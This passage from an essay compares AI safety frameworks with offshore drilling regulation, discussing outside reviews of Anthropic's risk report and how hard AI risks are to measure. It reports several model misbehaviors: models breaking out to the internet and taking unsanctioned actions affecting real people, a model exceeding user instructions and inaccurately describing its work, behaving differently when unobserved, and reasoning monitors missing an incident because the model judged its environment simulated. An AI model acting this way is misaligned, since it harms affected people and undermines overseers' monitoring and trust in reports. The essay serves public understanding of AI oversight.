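Anthropic has since built monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen, and found that they reliably catch the behavior seen in these incidents. That is encouraging, but it shows little about how they would handle other behavior, just as testing a capping stack on the well it was designed for shows little about how it would work on other wells. Separate monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

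### Outside reviews of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the version it gave METR, where it wrote that the pace might plausibly have more than doubled. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

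The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up the company's research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

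A reader with only the public report could not have known how close the number was. The MMS was in a similar position with BP's worst-case figure for an exploratory well, and it approved BP's plan. METR, by contrast, asked for the data, got much of it, and published its disagreement.

### Evidence against the comparison

METR's access is a good reason to doubt that AI frameworks are as empty as BP's plan for a deepwater blowout. From August to October 2026, METR saw Anthropic's internal training measurements and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented". Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment by METR early in the year (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). Nobody outside BP and the MMS appears to have examined BP's plan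 that closely before the spill.

The company still controls what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. That reason is plausible, and it also suits Anthropic commercially. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

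Access also varies between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not redact anything, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

The clearest counterexample is OpenAI's cancellation, in September 2026, of the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reported that the model could go beyond a user's instructions in these tests and then inaccurately describe what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model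 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

BP's stated recovery capacity would have been the same in a storm, whereas OpenAI changed what it did because of its tests, at some commercial cost. But this was only one decision, and OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model had met it. Outsiders can't tell how many models with similar faults other companies have released.

The AI companies have also been more open about near misses. Oil companies helped defeat a rule that would have made them report more accidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for further incidents, published what it found, and corrected its earlier account.

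### Units, and systems that adapt

Engineers can measure how much oil flows from a well, and researchers can test how much a skimmer collects. The low estimates of Macondo's flow were all in barrels a day, so better data eventually corrected them. The offshore rules were bad partly because regulators ignored measurements they could have obtained.

AI developers have no agreed unit for most of the dangers in their frameworks. METR's main estimate was that scores on a combined index of Anthropic's test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

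Rates of bad behavior depend heavily on the test. In its first search, Anthropic found break-ins in six of roughly 141,000 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. When the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither figure measures how likely a similar incident is in ordinary use.

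Unlike oil in a skimmer test, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues point out that advanced systems might hide dangerous abilities during tests or get around restrictions afterwards. There are already milder signs of this problem. For example, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

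Anthropic had the same difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident for two newer models. The newer models took harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time it was simulated, so Anthropic could not tell how they would have behaved on the real internet.
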